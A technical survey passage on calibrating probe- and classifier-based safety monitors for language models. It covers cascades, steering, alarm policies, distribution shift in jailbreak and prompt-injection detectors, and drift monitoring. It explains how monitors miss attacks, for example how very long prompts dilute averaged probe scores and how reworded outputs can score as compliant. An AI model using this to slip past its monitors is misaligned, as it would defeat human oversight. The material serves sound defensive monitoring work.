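Kramár and colleagues built a cascade from their cyberattack probe and a prompted Gemini model. A simple way to set the cascade's thresholds is to escalate every case within a fixed distance of the probe's single threshold. This makes the escalation band symmetric, but the best band is usually asymmetric. In the medical example, it extends 3.4 units of log-odds below the single threshold of 2.0% and 2.3 above it.

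Their method for finding a better pair starts by sending every case to the language model, then hands cases to the probe from both ends:

1. Sort the cases by probe score.
2. For each k, add up the change in error if the probe calls the k lowest-scoring cases compliant instead of leaving them to the language model. Call this total L(k).
3. Do the same for calling the k highest-scoring cases violations, and call this total R(k).
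4. Replace each curve with its lower convex hull, the shape of a string pulled tight beneath the points.
5. Merge the straight segments of the two hulls in order of slope, starting with the one that lowers error most per case.

Calling the lowest-scoring cases compliant doesn't affect the error on the highest-scoring ones, so the two ends can be treated separately. As long as the two groups don't overlap, the total change in error is L + R, the change at the low end plus the change at the high end. Taking the segments in order of slope therefore gives the lowest error for each number of language-model calls. Sorting takes most of the time, so the search is fast even with many cases.

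An invented example has ten cases, numbered from lowest to highest probe score. Cases 5, 7, 9 and 10 are violations. The language model's only mistakes are flagging case 2 and missing case 10.

| Cases handed to the probe | Language-model calls left | Total errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 |
| 10, as a violation | 9 | 1 |
| 1 and 2, as compliant | 7 | 0 |
| 3 and 4, as compliant, and 9, as a violation | 4 | 0 |
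| 5 and 6, as compliant | 2 | 1 |
| 7 and 8, as violations | 0 | 2 |

The language model and the probe each make two errors alone, but the cascade makes none with four calls. In this example, handing over case 1 alone doesn't reduce the error, but it is necessary for reaching case 2. The method uses the convex hull because it treats the two as one step.

An operator limited to an average of three calls could choose at random between the four-call and two-call policies, for an average of half an error. Such mixing is never needed to reach the lowest error, because a convex shape always has a minimum at a corner. Kramár and colleagues prefer fixed thresholds, partly because an attacker could exploit randomness by repeating a request.

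With the weights described earlier, the selected probe had a test error of 2.64% and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 2.04%. Sending about 8% of cases to Flash gave a lower error than either one alone. Sending more cases raised the error, since Flash makes mistakes on some cases that the probe gets right. Cascades with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro were worse than those with Flash at every cost, even though the comparison treated Pro's reasoning tokens as free.

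The evidence that the cascade beats Flash is weak. The confidence intervals are wide and overlap for most points on the cost curves. Kramár and colleagues also plotted the curves by sweeping thresholds on the test data, which makes the lowest point look somewhat better than it would on new data. The 8% figure is uncertain too, as an appendix gives about 3% for the same pair of thresholds. The cost saving is more convincing than the accuracy gain, because a cascade that only matched Flash while calling it on 8% of cases would still be valuable.

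### Anthropic's production system

Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade from two language models. The smaller model, about a third the size of the larger, screened every exchange and passed about 10% to the larger one. They set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks. The cascade used much less compute than one large classifier running on everything would, but the smaller model still accounted for about 77% of the cascade's compute because it processed all the traffic.

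Their production system replaces the smaller model with a linear probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5's hidden states. When the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the prompt and the response together. The system then computes

final score = 0.55 × probe log-odds + 0.45 × classifier log-odds

and flags the exchange if this is above a final threshold. Unlike the Gemini cascade, this system never blocks on the probe's score alone, but the probe continues to influence the decision after escalation.

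In the month-long shadow deployment, the probe escalated about 5.5% of all traffic and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the escalated exchanges. The next table compares the system with its predecessors.

| System | Computation, last generation = 100 | Production traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Last generation, separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
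| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two language models in a cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The clearest benefit is lower compute use. The production system flagged slightly more traffic than the two systems before it, although differences in the traffic could explain this. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in refusals, from the 0.38% published for the original system to 0.05%. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about a third.

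Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system refused. The figure therefore includes any real attacks that were refused, so false alarms make up at most 0.05% of traffic. It doesn't measure how many violations the system missed.

### Why added scores need comparable scales

Suppose an escalated response has a probe log-odds of 2 and a classifier log-odds of −3. With Anthropic's weights, the final score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25. If engineers retrain the probe and all its log-odds double, the score becomes 2.20 − 1.35 = 0.85, and a system with a final threshold of 0 would flag the response.

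Weights can compensate for a difference in scale between two classifiers, but only for the versions engineers chose them for. After retraining either classifier, the operator has to recalibrate the scores or refit the weights. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that raw scores from different types of probe can have different centres, so these probes need calibrating from the start.

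The weighted average isn't a calibrated probability, even when the scores are on comparable scales. If the probe and the classifier each give log-odds of 2.2, a probability of about 90%, the average is also 2.2, whether or not they rely on the same evidence. The average therefore needs its own threshold, and its own calibration map if the operator wants probabilities.

Combining two classifiers helps most when they make different mistakes. On recorded jailbreak attempts, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe and the Haiku classifier also worked better than averaging the two external classifiers. They chose the weights for this comparison on the test set, which somewhat favours the averages, but equal weights did nearly as well.

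### Steering changes the score it relies on

A system can try to change a response during generation instead of blocking it. Steering does this by adding a vector to the model's hidden states, usually one that points toward a desired behaviour. *GAPS* (2026) describes methods that multiply this vector by a gate between 0 and 1. One uses a probe's output as the gate, so the steering is stronger when the probe detects more of the unwanted behaviour.

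A probe's threshold may no longer be valid once steering starts. Let w be the probe's weights, with length ‖w‖, and suppose the system adds α times the unit vector w/‖w‖ to the hidden state. As *RAPTOR* (2026) shows, the probe's log-odds then change by exactly

α × ‖w‖

whatever happens to the text. Suppose ‖w‖ is 0.5 and the probe gives the medical assistant's draft a 90% chance of breaking the dose rule. Setting α to about −13.6 lowers that figure to 1%. The assistant might still recommend a dose.

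Some methods use a probe's confidence to set the strength of steering. *VISPA* (2026), which steers models toward chosen values, uses the smallest strength that brings the probe's confidence to a target. This is a reasonable way to limit steering, but the same probe's score at that layer is not evidence that the steering worked, because the strength was chosen to produce that score.

Steering may change the score without changing the behaviour. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction, including using the weight vector of a probe that predicted correct answers. None consistently changed the success rate on new questions, although the tests were small. A probe's direction may correlate with a behaviour without having much influence on it.

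Steering strong enough to change behaviour can also produce hidden states unlike those in the calibration set. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), adding a vector as large as the natural difference between two tasks at one layer had almost no effect, and only a much larger one changed the models' answers.

A probe may still rank steered cases well. *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) steered models playing the ultimatum game, in which one player accepts or rejects another's offer. The average probe score rose with the intended strength of the effect, but choices to accept kept higher scores than choices to reject. A new threshold could work in such a case, though the old one would not.

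The operator should collect responses with steering switched on, label them by reading the text, and calibrate the classifier on their scores. They need to repeat this if they change the steering strength. Steering can affect even a probe that reads the activations before each edit, because earlier edits influence later tokens.

### A probe-controlled gate that did not help

Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, tested whether a probe could be used to decide when to steer a model during mathematical reasoning, not whether it could do so for compliance. Reasoning models often stop to recheck their work, and VERS adds a fixed vector at paragraph breaks to reduce this. The vector shortens answers but sometimes prevents a check that would have corrected a mistake.

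Vitenko trained a probe on Qwen3-1.7B's hidden states to predict, at each paragraph break, whether a useful check was about to start. A check counted as useful if it turned a wrong answer into a right one. The probe had an AUROC of 0.84. When its score was above a threshold, the system left that paragraph break and the next three unsteered.

For comparison, another version skipped random blocks of four breaks, often enough to leave about the same share unsteered. Both versions answered each of 400 hard questions four times.

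| | Probe-controlled gate | Random skipping |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks left unsteered | 27.8% | 28.2% |
| Accuracy | 86.75% | 87.75% |
| Tokens saved, compared with no steering | 20.1% | 29.5% |
| Useful checks kept per answer | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Redundant checks kept per answer | 7.6 | 2.9 |

The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance (the 95% interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 0.6 points better for the gate), but the loss in token savings is clear.

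The low base rate explains much of the result, since only about 0.5% of paragraph breaks came just before a useful check. Vitenko set the threshold to flag the highest-scoring 10% of breaks. On unsteered answers held out from training, this threshold caught 37% of the useful checks, compared with 10% for random choice, but that implies a precision of only about 2%. Each alarm also left four breaks unsteered, often at the start of a run of pointless rechecking.

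The probe also flagged 12.1% of eligible breaks during steering instead of 10%, a change too small to explain the failure. The experiment tested only one gate at one threshold, but it shows the value of a random control. Without one, an operator might credit the probe for an improvement that came from steering less often.

### When accurate alarms make outcomes worse

In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model to predict from an agent's steps whether it would fail. This critic had an AUROC of 0.94, but it reduced agents' success once its alarms triggered an intervention. Gao cites the result in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*. The critic was not an activation probe, but the same problem can affect any monitor.

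When the critic put the probability of failure above 0.6, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it retry, or added a warning to the agent's context. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the agent MiniMax-M2.1 succeeded 64.0% of the time without intervention and 34.7% to 38.5% with it. The other two agents' success rates fell much less, and one version of the intervention left GLM-4.7's unchanged. The critic was least accurate on MiniMax-M2.1, but still had an AUROC of 0.897 there.

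An intervention can rescue a task that would have failed or disrupt one that would have succeeded. Let p be the failure rate without intervention, r the share of those failures that become successes, and d the share of successes that become failures. The success rate changes by

p × r − (1 − p) × d

so the intervention helps when p > d / (r + d). This has the same form as the cost threshold, with disruption as the harm of acting and recovery as the benefit.

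Vasudev and colleagues tested whether a better threshold would solve the problem. For the agent Qwen-3-8B, the best of six thresholds gave 54% success on HotPotQA, compared with 57% without intervention. Intervening at random steps, at the same rate as the critic, gave 49%, compared with 51% for the critic at its usual threshold. With only 100 questions, these small differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that interrupting the agent caused most of the harm. Nearly all the harm came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent often already had a correct answer.

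Even with perfect prediction, intervening only on tasks that would otherwise fail would have raised success by only an estimated 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and keeping the better result would have raised it by 7 to 11 points, if the system could always tell which result was better.

Intervention did help Qwen-3-8B on ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks where it usually failed. In a pilot of 50 tasks, r was 12% and d was 56%, which put the break-even failure rate at 82%. Because p was higher, at 89%, the rule correctly predicted a gain. On the full set of 202 tasks, success rose from 5.8% to 8.6% with the better of the two interventions triggered by uncalibrated probabilities.

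The pilot is a good idea, but the rule adds little to a direct comparison of success rates, because it predicts a gain exactly when the pilot shows one. The separate estimates of r and d are also unreliable. The estimate of d depends on only about five of the 50 tasks, the ones that succeeded without intervention. Agents can also succeed on one run and fail on the next without intervention, and the calculation counts some of this variation as disruption or recovery. An operator can measure this variation by running the same tasks twice with the monitor switched off.

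### How blocking hides outcomes

An operator who wants to recalibrate needs to know which alarms were correct. An annotator can still read a finished response that the medical assistant withheld, but if a probe stops the assistant before it answers, nobody can see whether the answer would have contained a dose. Steering and rewriting replace the original outcome, and closing a conversation prevents any later turns. Gao notes that stopping at the first alarm suppresses later attempts, so a system that does this needs its own calibration and test.

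Calibrating only on cases that weren't blocked can make a threshold steadily worse. Suppose the operator blocks 1% of compliant cases and resets the threshold every month to block the highest-scoring 1% of the compliant cases that got through. The blocked cases had the highest scores, so the second threshold is too low and blocks about 2% of all compliant cases. The third blocks about 3%, and the twelfth blocks more than 11%, even if the traffic never changes.

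An operator who looks only at released responses will also underestimate the base rate. With the probe that catches 70% of violations at a 1% false-alarm rate, 150 of the 98,655 released responses break the rule, which gives an estimate of 0.15% instead of 0.5%.

A shadow deployment like Anthropic's avoids this problem because the monitor doesn't affect the conversation. Once blocking starts, the operator can still observe some outcomes by having the assistant answer a random sample of blocked prompts, say 5%, without showing users the answers. An annotator labels these answers, and each one counts as 20 cases in the calibration set because only one in 20 blocked prompts was sampled. For an agent that can send messages or spend money, the hidden run has to take place in a simulated environment. Hidden runs can't show what a real user would have asked next, so they are more useful for calibrating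 decisions about single responses than about whole conversations.

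## Why calibration fails on new kinds of traffic

The thresholds and probabilities described so far are reliable only if the calibration cases resemble the cases the system will judge. Live traffic drifts away from the calibration cases over time as users bring new questions, violations become more or less common, and engineers replace the model or reword the rule. Such a difference is called a distribution shift, and the damage it does depends on what has changed.

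### Three changes and what each one breaks

Under covariate shift, a new kind of input changes how often different hidden states occur, but not the chance that a response with given hidden states is a violation. A new base rate changes how common violations are, but the hidden states of violations and of compliant responses are each distributed as before. If the relation between hidden states and violations changes, a response with the same hidden states has a different chance of being a violation.

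| Change | Example | Probabilities | False-alarm limit | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of input | Nurses start using the medical assistant | Hold only if they were right for each kind of input | Usually breaks | May improve or worsen |
| New base rate | Violations double but look the same | Break, by a constant in log-odds | Holds | Holds |
| New relation | The operator rewords the rule or replaces the model | Break | Often breaks | May hold or break |

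Suppose answers to nurses grow to 10% of compliant responses, and the probe flags 30% of those but only 1% of the others. The overall false-alarm rate rises from 1% to 3.9%, and about three quarters of the false alarms interrupt nurses. The probabilities may still be correct if answers to nurses really do break the rule more often. An operator who set the threshold by weighing the harm of missed violations against that of false alarms would then still make the right decisions, while one who set it to keep false alarms at 1% would be far over that limit. But a calibration map fitted to parents' questions gives the correct average violation rate at each score only for that mix of questions, so the probabilities can also become inaccurate when the mix changes.

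By contrast, a new base rate doesn't change the false-alarm rate, the detection rate or AUROC, because none of them depends on the sizes of the two classes. The threshold therefore still meets the false-alarm budget. Decisions based on costs are wrong until the operator corrects the log-odds for the new base rate, as described earlier.

Rewording a rule can greatly reduce a probe's precision while barely changing its false-alarm rate. Suppose 200 of the medical assistant's 500 daily violations only repeat the dose printed on a package, and the operator rewords the rule to allow this. A probe that catches 70% of the old violations still flags 140 of these responses, which now count as false alarms. The false-alarm rate rises only from 1.0% to 1.1%, but precision falls from 26% to 16%.

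### Why tight budgets suffer most

Assume that the scores of compliant responses follow a normal curve, and measure them in standard deviations from their average. A 5% false-alarm budget puts the threshold at 1.645. If new traffic raises every compliant score by half a standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.145 above the new average, and 12.6% of compliant responses exceed it. In general, if z is the original threshold, δ is the rise and Φ(v) is the share of a standard normal curve below v, the new false-alarm rate is

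1 − Φ(z − δ)

| Change in compliant scores | 5% budget becomes | 1% budget becomes | 0.1% budget becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise by half a standard deviation | 12.6% | 3.4% | 0.48% |
| Rise by one standard deviation | 26% | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| Same average, spread 20% wider | 8.5% | 2.6% | 0.50% |
| Fall by half a standard deviation | 1.6% | 0.24% | 0.02% |

A rise of half a standard deviation multiplies the false-alarm rate by 2.5 at the 5% budget, 3.4 at the 1% budget and 4.8 at the 0.1% budget. The increase is proportionally larger at tighter budgets because the ratio of the new curve's height to the old one's grows further into the tail, from two at the 5% threshold to four at the 0.1% threshold.

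With a 1% budget, this shift would raise the medical assistant's false alarms from 995 to about 3,370 a day, but AUROC would change little. If the scores of violations also follow a normal curve with the same spread, a probe that catches 70% of them at a 1% false-alarm rate has an AUROC of 0.978. If only the compliant scores rise, AUROC falls to 0.952. If the violations' scores also rise by the same amount, AUROC doesn't change and the detection rate goes up from 70% to 85%, so an operator who tracked only detection would think the probe had improved.

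Shifts can be much larger than half a standard deviation. *CyberCane* (2026) tested three trained text classifiers for phishing emails, with thresholds set for a 1% false-alarm rate on two email collections. On a third collection, they flagged 20% to 23% of legitimate emails, which corresponds to a rise in scores of about one and a half standard deviations if the scores follow a normal curve. Stricter thresholds that had flagged no legitimate emails in validation still flagged at least 8.9%. When calibration and test emails came from a single collection, all the methods stayed near the false-alarm budget. These classifiers use text rather than hidden states, but a shift in scores affects the false-alarm rate in the same way for both.

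### Curated prompts and real users

In November 2026, Tehabsim and colleagues published a direct test of whether false-alarm limits carry over from curated prompts to real ones. They used four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and four detectors that read a model's internals:

- a linear probe, trained on 800 benign and 800 malicious prompts
- MTK, which looks at how benign and malicious reference prompts rank by distance from a new prompt, layer by layer
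- GradSafe, which compares gradients, the directions in which a training step would change the model's weights
- HiddenDetect, which analyses hidden states

A fifth detector measured perplexity, or how improbable a prompt's text is under a language model. Tehabsim and colleagues set each threshold at the 95th percentile of scores on 200 prompts from Dolly, a collection of curated instructions. They then applied the thresholds to 500 benign prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, two collections of real users' prompts.

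The table shows the linear probe's results. The last two columns give its average detection rate over twelve families of jailbreak attack, first with the Dolly threshold and then with a new threshold set for 5% on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts.

| Model | ToxicChat prompts flagged | WildChat prompts flagged | Detection, Dolly threshold | Detection, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
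| Llama-3 | 12.4% | 17.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 25.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 15.2% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

With only 200 calibration prompts, a false-alarm rate of up to about 9% could have been due to chance. The linear probe exceeded that rate on every model and on both collections. If benign scores follow a normal curve, the probe's ToxicChat results correspond to a rise in those scores of 0.5 to 0.8 standard deviations. With a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate, the same rise would produce a rate between 3% and 6%.

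On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5% of benign prompts. The exception, HiddenDetect on Mistral, flagged 1.6% of benign prompts but caught only 3.7% of attacks at the same threshold.

Sample size doesn't explain the overruns. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly sample, it still raised fewer false alarms than it did with the Dolly threshold. They ran this control only for MTK. Removing WildChat prompts with explicit signs of a jailbreak also made little difference, but some mislabelled prompts may remain because an automatic process assigned WildChat's benign labels.

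The linear probe's overrun is probably due in part to its training on Dolly prompts. Dolly supplied 300 of its 800 benign training prompts, so the probe had learned to give such prompts low scores, and a threshold based on those scores will be too low for other prompts. This can't be the whole explanation, because the perplexity detector learned nothing from Dolly and still flagged 12% to 17% of ToxicChat prompts. Thresholds carried over better, though not exactly, between the two collections of real prompts.

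Recalibrating on ToxicChat cut the linear probe's false-alarm rate to about 3% to 5%, but detection fell by 20 to 36 percentage points. The higher detection rates had depended on a threshold too low for real traffic. At a 1% false-alarm budget, the linear probe caught only 19% to 42% of attacks, even though its average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.95. Anyone comparing detectors should therefore use thresholds that keep to the budget on realistic traffic.

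Even two samples from the same benchmark can differ enough to make calibration fail. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, for example, the AgentDojo monitor exceeded its certified 10% budget.

### What moves the scores

A probe's score can rise for reasons unrelated to the rule. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that probes for planted instructions can pass the standard tests by tracking how far an agent has got in a conversation and how much text it has just read. An agent that begins to read longer documents could then set off more alarms even when there is no attack.

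The subject and tone of a prompt can have a similar effect. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tested probes for harmful requests on four models, using each probe's default threshold. The probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, but 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming prompts mentioned earlier. The false-alarm rate would therefore depend mainly on what share of harmless requests sound alarming. If 1% did, they would add about 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points to the rate, and if 20% did, they would add about 6 to 8.

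With a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the public benchmark used for training, the same probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, another public benchmark. Overfitting to XSTest may explain part of that drop. The probes also ranked prompts less accurately, with AUROC between 0.88 and 0.93 on unseen types of XSTest prompt but between 0.67 and 0.84 on OR-Bench. A new threshold would therefore recover only some of the lost detection.

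Replacing the model, by contrast, raised false positives on OR-Bench, though the old probes ranked prompts about as well as before. Developers had made each new model by further training the base model on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, which rotated the direction separating unsafe from safe prompts by 30 to 35 degrees. AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.042, but at the same threshold the probes now flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless but alarming prompts. Adding roughly the same amount to every prompt's score would produce this pattern, because it would push more prompts over the threshold without changing their order.

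Rachmil and colleagues saw something similar when they moved their whitening detector from dialogues to records of agents' tasks. It still separated compliant from violating records with an AUROC of 0.87, but its F1 was only 0.67 with the original threshold, and the best threshold had changed. When a detector ranks new traffic well but classifies it poorly, resetting the threshold may be enough.

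### Very long prompts

The cyberattack probes of Kramár and colleagues failed on long prompts in two opposite ways. Their short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens. They made long harmless prompts by adding code from public repositories to ordinary coding requests, which brought the average length to more than 900,000 tokens. They built the long attacks similarly, placing the harmful request before the code, after it or between two repositories.

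The table compares three probes trained and calibrated without any long prompts.

| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Short ordinary prompts flagged | Long ordinary prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Average with learned weights | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Sum of 20 maximums | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 82.1% |

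The three probes had similar error rates on short prompts, so testing only on short prompts would not have revealed the difference.

Averaging scores across all tokens dilutes the harmful part more as the prompt gets longer. Suppose a harmful request has 200 tokens that score 4, and every other token scores −3. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is −1.6, well above the −3 of a harmless prompt. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it is −2.998, and ordinary variation between pieces of code would hide the difference.

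Learned attention weights, which let some tokens count for more than others, delay this problem but don't remove it. If each of the 200 harmful tokens counts 150 times as much as a harmless one, the harmful tokens make up about 75% of the total weight in a prompt of 10,000 tokens but only about 3% in a prompt of 900,000.

A maximum has the opposite problem, since it tends to rise with length. If each harmless token independently had a 1 in 500,000 chance of setting off an alarm, a harmless prompt of 5,000 tokens would raise a false alarm 1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens would do so 83% of the time. The actual probe's measured rates were close to these, at 1.1% and 82.1%, even though tokens in real code are not independent and the probe added up the maximums of 20 separate scores.

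The two failures probably call for different remedies. The probe based on maximums caught every long attack, so a higher threshold may work for long prompts. The plain average flagged 0.9% of long attacks and 0.5% of long harmless prompts, so it hardly distinguished between them at its threshold, and moving the threshold is unlikely to help much. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected limits the dilution with ten-token windows.

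Prompts this long are an extreme test, close to Gemini's limit, but smaller changes in length also matter when few false alarms can be tolerated. If the medical assistant's probe used the maximum score and a model update doubled the length of the assistant's answers, a 1% false-alarm rate could rise to about 2% even if the assistant's advice about doses stayed the same.

### Shifts that lower the false-alarm rate

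Traffic can also be easier than the calibration data. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On Anthropic's production traffic, the system with separate classifiers for inputs and outputs refused 0.073%, and the system with a single classifier for the whole exchange refused 0.038%. The classifiers in both systems were fine-tuned language models, not probes.

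One possible reason is that WildChat contains open jailbreak attempts, which a classifier should refuse and which may be rarer in Anthropic's traffic. The refusals include any real attacks, so they can't be used to calculate exactly how the false-alarm rate changed. The two systems also protected different Claude models, which may have had different users. Still, the same calibration set left one system 27% below its target and the other 62% below, so an operator can't measure the error for one classifier and assume it applies to another.

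Setting the threshold too high causes fewer unnecessary refusals, but the system misses some violations that a lower threshold would have caught within the budget.

A single threshold can err in both directions at once. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) set a probe's threshold so that 10% of tokens in the Pile, a large collection of text, would exceed it. On new text from the Pile, 10.1% did, compared with 3.8% for answers with many numbers and 12.7% for chat instructions. These are shares of all tokens, not false-alarm rates, but if an operator's traffic combined the last two kinds of text, the threshold would be too high for the answers and too low for the instructions, even though the overall share could be close to 10%.

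### Conformal coverage under social pressure

A conformal guarantee can fail even when the questions stay the same. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. They calibrated prediction sets for 90% coverage on the probabilities the models gave when answering alone. They then showed each model the same questions with an invented conversation in which other language models all gave the same wrong answer.

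Coverage fell from 90.0% to 73.9% when the invented peers unanimously gave a wrong answer. It rose to about 94% when they disagreed with one another or all gave the right answer, so the unanimous wrong answers caused the loss, not the mere presence of a conversation.

Pressure from peers often lowered the probability of the correct answer below the prediction set's cutoff. In one of the three runs, the correct answer dropped out of the set for 19.8% of the questions and entered it for 3.2%, so coverage fell by 16.6 percentage points. The coverage proof doesn't apply here because scores from models answering alone are not exchangeable with scores from models under pressure.

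Hu and Su call this a score-mechanism shift, a case where the relation between the model's scores and the right answers changes. A standard correction for new kinds of input gives more weight to calibration cases that have become more common in use. It would have no effect here, because the questions are equally common before and after. Using a separate cutoff for each model didn't solve the problem either, since coverage was about 90% for Gemma-2-9B but between 61% and 74% for the other three.

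When Hu and Su combined the four models into one predictor, its overall coverage under pressure was 75.7%. But among questions where the predictor had been only just confident enough to include the right answer, coverage fell from 87.3% to 47.4%.

Abstaining on uncertain cases gave only partial protection. Hu and Su tested a policy that acts when the prediction set contains one answer and otherwise sends the question to a human. In 12.1% of the questions where pressure had changed the combined predictor's top choice from right to wrong, the set contained only the wrong answer, so the system would have acted on it without review. The figure was 71.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, a larger model that they tested on its own, although the model had been the most confident of those they tested when answering alone.

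These experiments used the models' own answer probabilities, so they don't show how a compliance probe would respond. The medical assistant could face a comparable change if users began to say that a doctor and a pharmacist had already confirmed the dose. These claims would change the hidden states even if the question stayed the same, so a threshold calibrated on questions without them would carry no guarantee for the new ones.

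## Detecting drift and recalibrating after deployment

The medical assistant's operator has to detect a distribution shift from the probe's scores and a limited number of labels, then work out what changed before repairing anything.

### What an operator can see without labels

The flag rate is the easiest measure to watch. On an ordinary day the probe flags 1,345 of 100,000 responses. If this rises to 2,000 and the extra flags are all false alarms, the false-alarm rate has gone from 1% to 1.7%, and only about 18% of alarms are correct. If instead the false-alarm and detection rates haven't changed, violations must have nearly tripled, to about 1,450 a day, and about 51% of alarms are correct. A higher false-alarm rate may call for a higher threshold, and more violations may call for a lower one. Reading 100 randomly chosen flagged responses is enough to tell which explanation is right.

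The median score can also help distinguish the two explanations. More than 98% of responses are compliant under either one, so extra violations barely move the median. If it has risen, compliant traffic has probably changed. A steady median doesn't rule out such a change, since a small group such as nurses can trigger many false alarms without moving it.

A steady flag rate is also weak evidence that the classifier still catches violations. Users might find a wording that gets the assistant to give doses in answers that score like ordinary compliant ones. Another 500 violations a day would then not change the flag rate.

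Some label-free methods try to raise an alert only when a shift harms the classifier's performance. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, replace a classifier's last layer with a probability distribution over many plausible versions of it. They measure how often each version disagrees with the main classifier on a batch of new cases, and compare the highest rate with the rates on batches of the original traffic. If traffic hasn't changed, a test at the 5% level raises a false alert on about 5% of batches. These methods can ignore harmless shifts only under assumptions about the shift and the true labels, and an operator can't check those assumptions without labels. No method of this kind can detect a reworded rule, because the responses and their hidden states don't change.

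### Finding the violations the probe missed

False alarms are easy to find because they are among the flagged responses. The 150 missed violations are among 98,655 unflagged responses, so a random review of 1,000 finds about 1.5 of them on average and has a 22% chance of finding none. If the number of misses doubled, the day's review would still find two or fewer about 41% of the time.

Reviewers can find more missed violations by reading high-scoring unflagged responses more often than low-scoring ones. The loose threshold from the earlier comparison, which flags 85% of violations and 5% of compliant responses, divides the unflagged responses into these two bands.

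| Unflagged responses | Number | Violations | Reviewed | Found on average | Each find counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the loose threshold | 4,055 | 75 | 500 | 9.2 | 8.1 |
| Below it | 94,600 | 75 | 500 | 0.4 | 189 |

Reviewers read one in 8.1 responses in the upper band and one in 189 in the lower band, so each violation they find counts as 8.1 or 189 violations respectively. The weighted total averages 150, which is the correct number.

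This plan finds about six times as many violations as random review, which is useful for recalibrating and retraining, but it doesn't make the estimate of total misses more precise. The standard error is about 120 a day under either plan, because most of the uncertainty comes from the lower band, where each violation found adds 189 to the estimate. Assigning 830 reviews to the lower band and 170 to the upper reduces the error to about 100. Averaging over 30 days reduces it to about 22, even with reviews split equally between the bands.

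Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system of this kind that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year. It estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a policy. Leaving out the factor for views, it samples each item with a probability proportional to

s^γ + ε

where s is a risk score, γ controls how strongly the sample favours high scores, and ε is a small positive floor. Without the floor, items with scores near zero would almost never enter the sample. In simulations, values of γ from 0.5 to 2 worked well and larger ones did much worse. If the risk score itself drifts, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased, because the weights come from the known sampling probabilities.

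Pinterest uses a language model to label the sample, which cut the cost by more than a factor of ten. An operator can correct the estimate for labelling errors. If the labeller recognises a share r of violations and wrongly marks a share f of compliant items, the measured rate m and the true rate θ satisfy

θ = (m − f) / (r − f)

With r = 90% and f = 0.1%, the medical assistant's 150 misses would look like 234. The correction recovers 150 only if f is accurate. Two errors among 2,000 known compliant responses would give an estimate of 0.1% for f, but the true value could be from 0.01% to 0.36%. As with human labels, having a person check every response that the labeller marks as a violation is safer. When Pinterest gets an alert, experts check the items that most influence the estimate before anyone accepts the change as real.

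### Tests that an operator can check every day

An operator who tests calibration every day at the 5% level should expect about 18 false alerts a year even if nothing changes. Anytime-valid tests avoid this by keeping a running total, like a gambler's money, that starts at 1 and rises or falls with a bet on each new case. The bets are fair if nothing has changed. If the operator raises an alert only when the total reaches 20, the chance of ever raising a false alert is at most 1 in 20, however long monitoring lasts.

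PITMonitor, which Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, applies to calibration, works as follows:

1. Combine the prediction and the true outcome into a number U between 0 and 1. If the predictions are calibrated, U is uniformly distributed.
2. Find the rank of U among all the values so far, and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1. If calibration is stable, even if it is bad, these rescaled ranks are uniform.
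3. Bet that the next rank will fall where earlier ranks have been most common. The payoff e is above 1 if it does and below 1 if it doesn't.
4. Update the total M, and raise an alert when it reaches 20.

Because the date of the change is unknown, PITMonitor divides the initial stake among all possible starting times. The update is

M_t = e_t × (M_{t−1} + 1 / (t(t + 1)))

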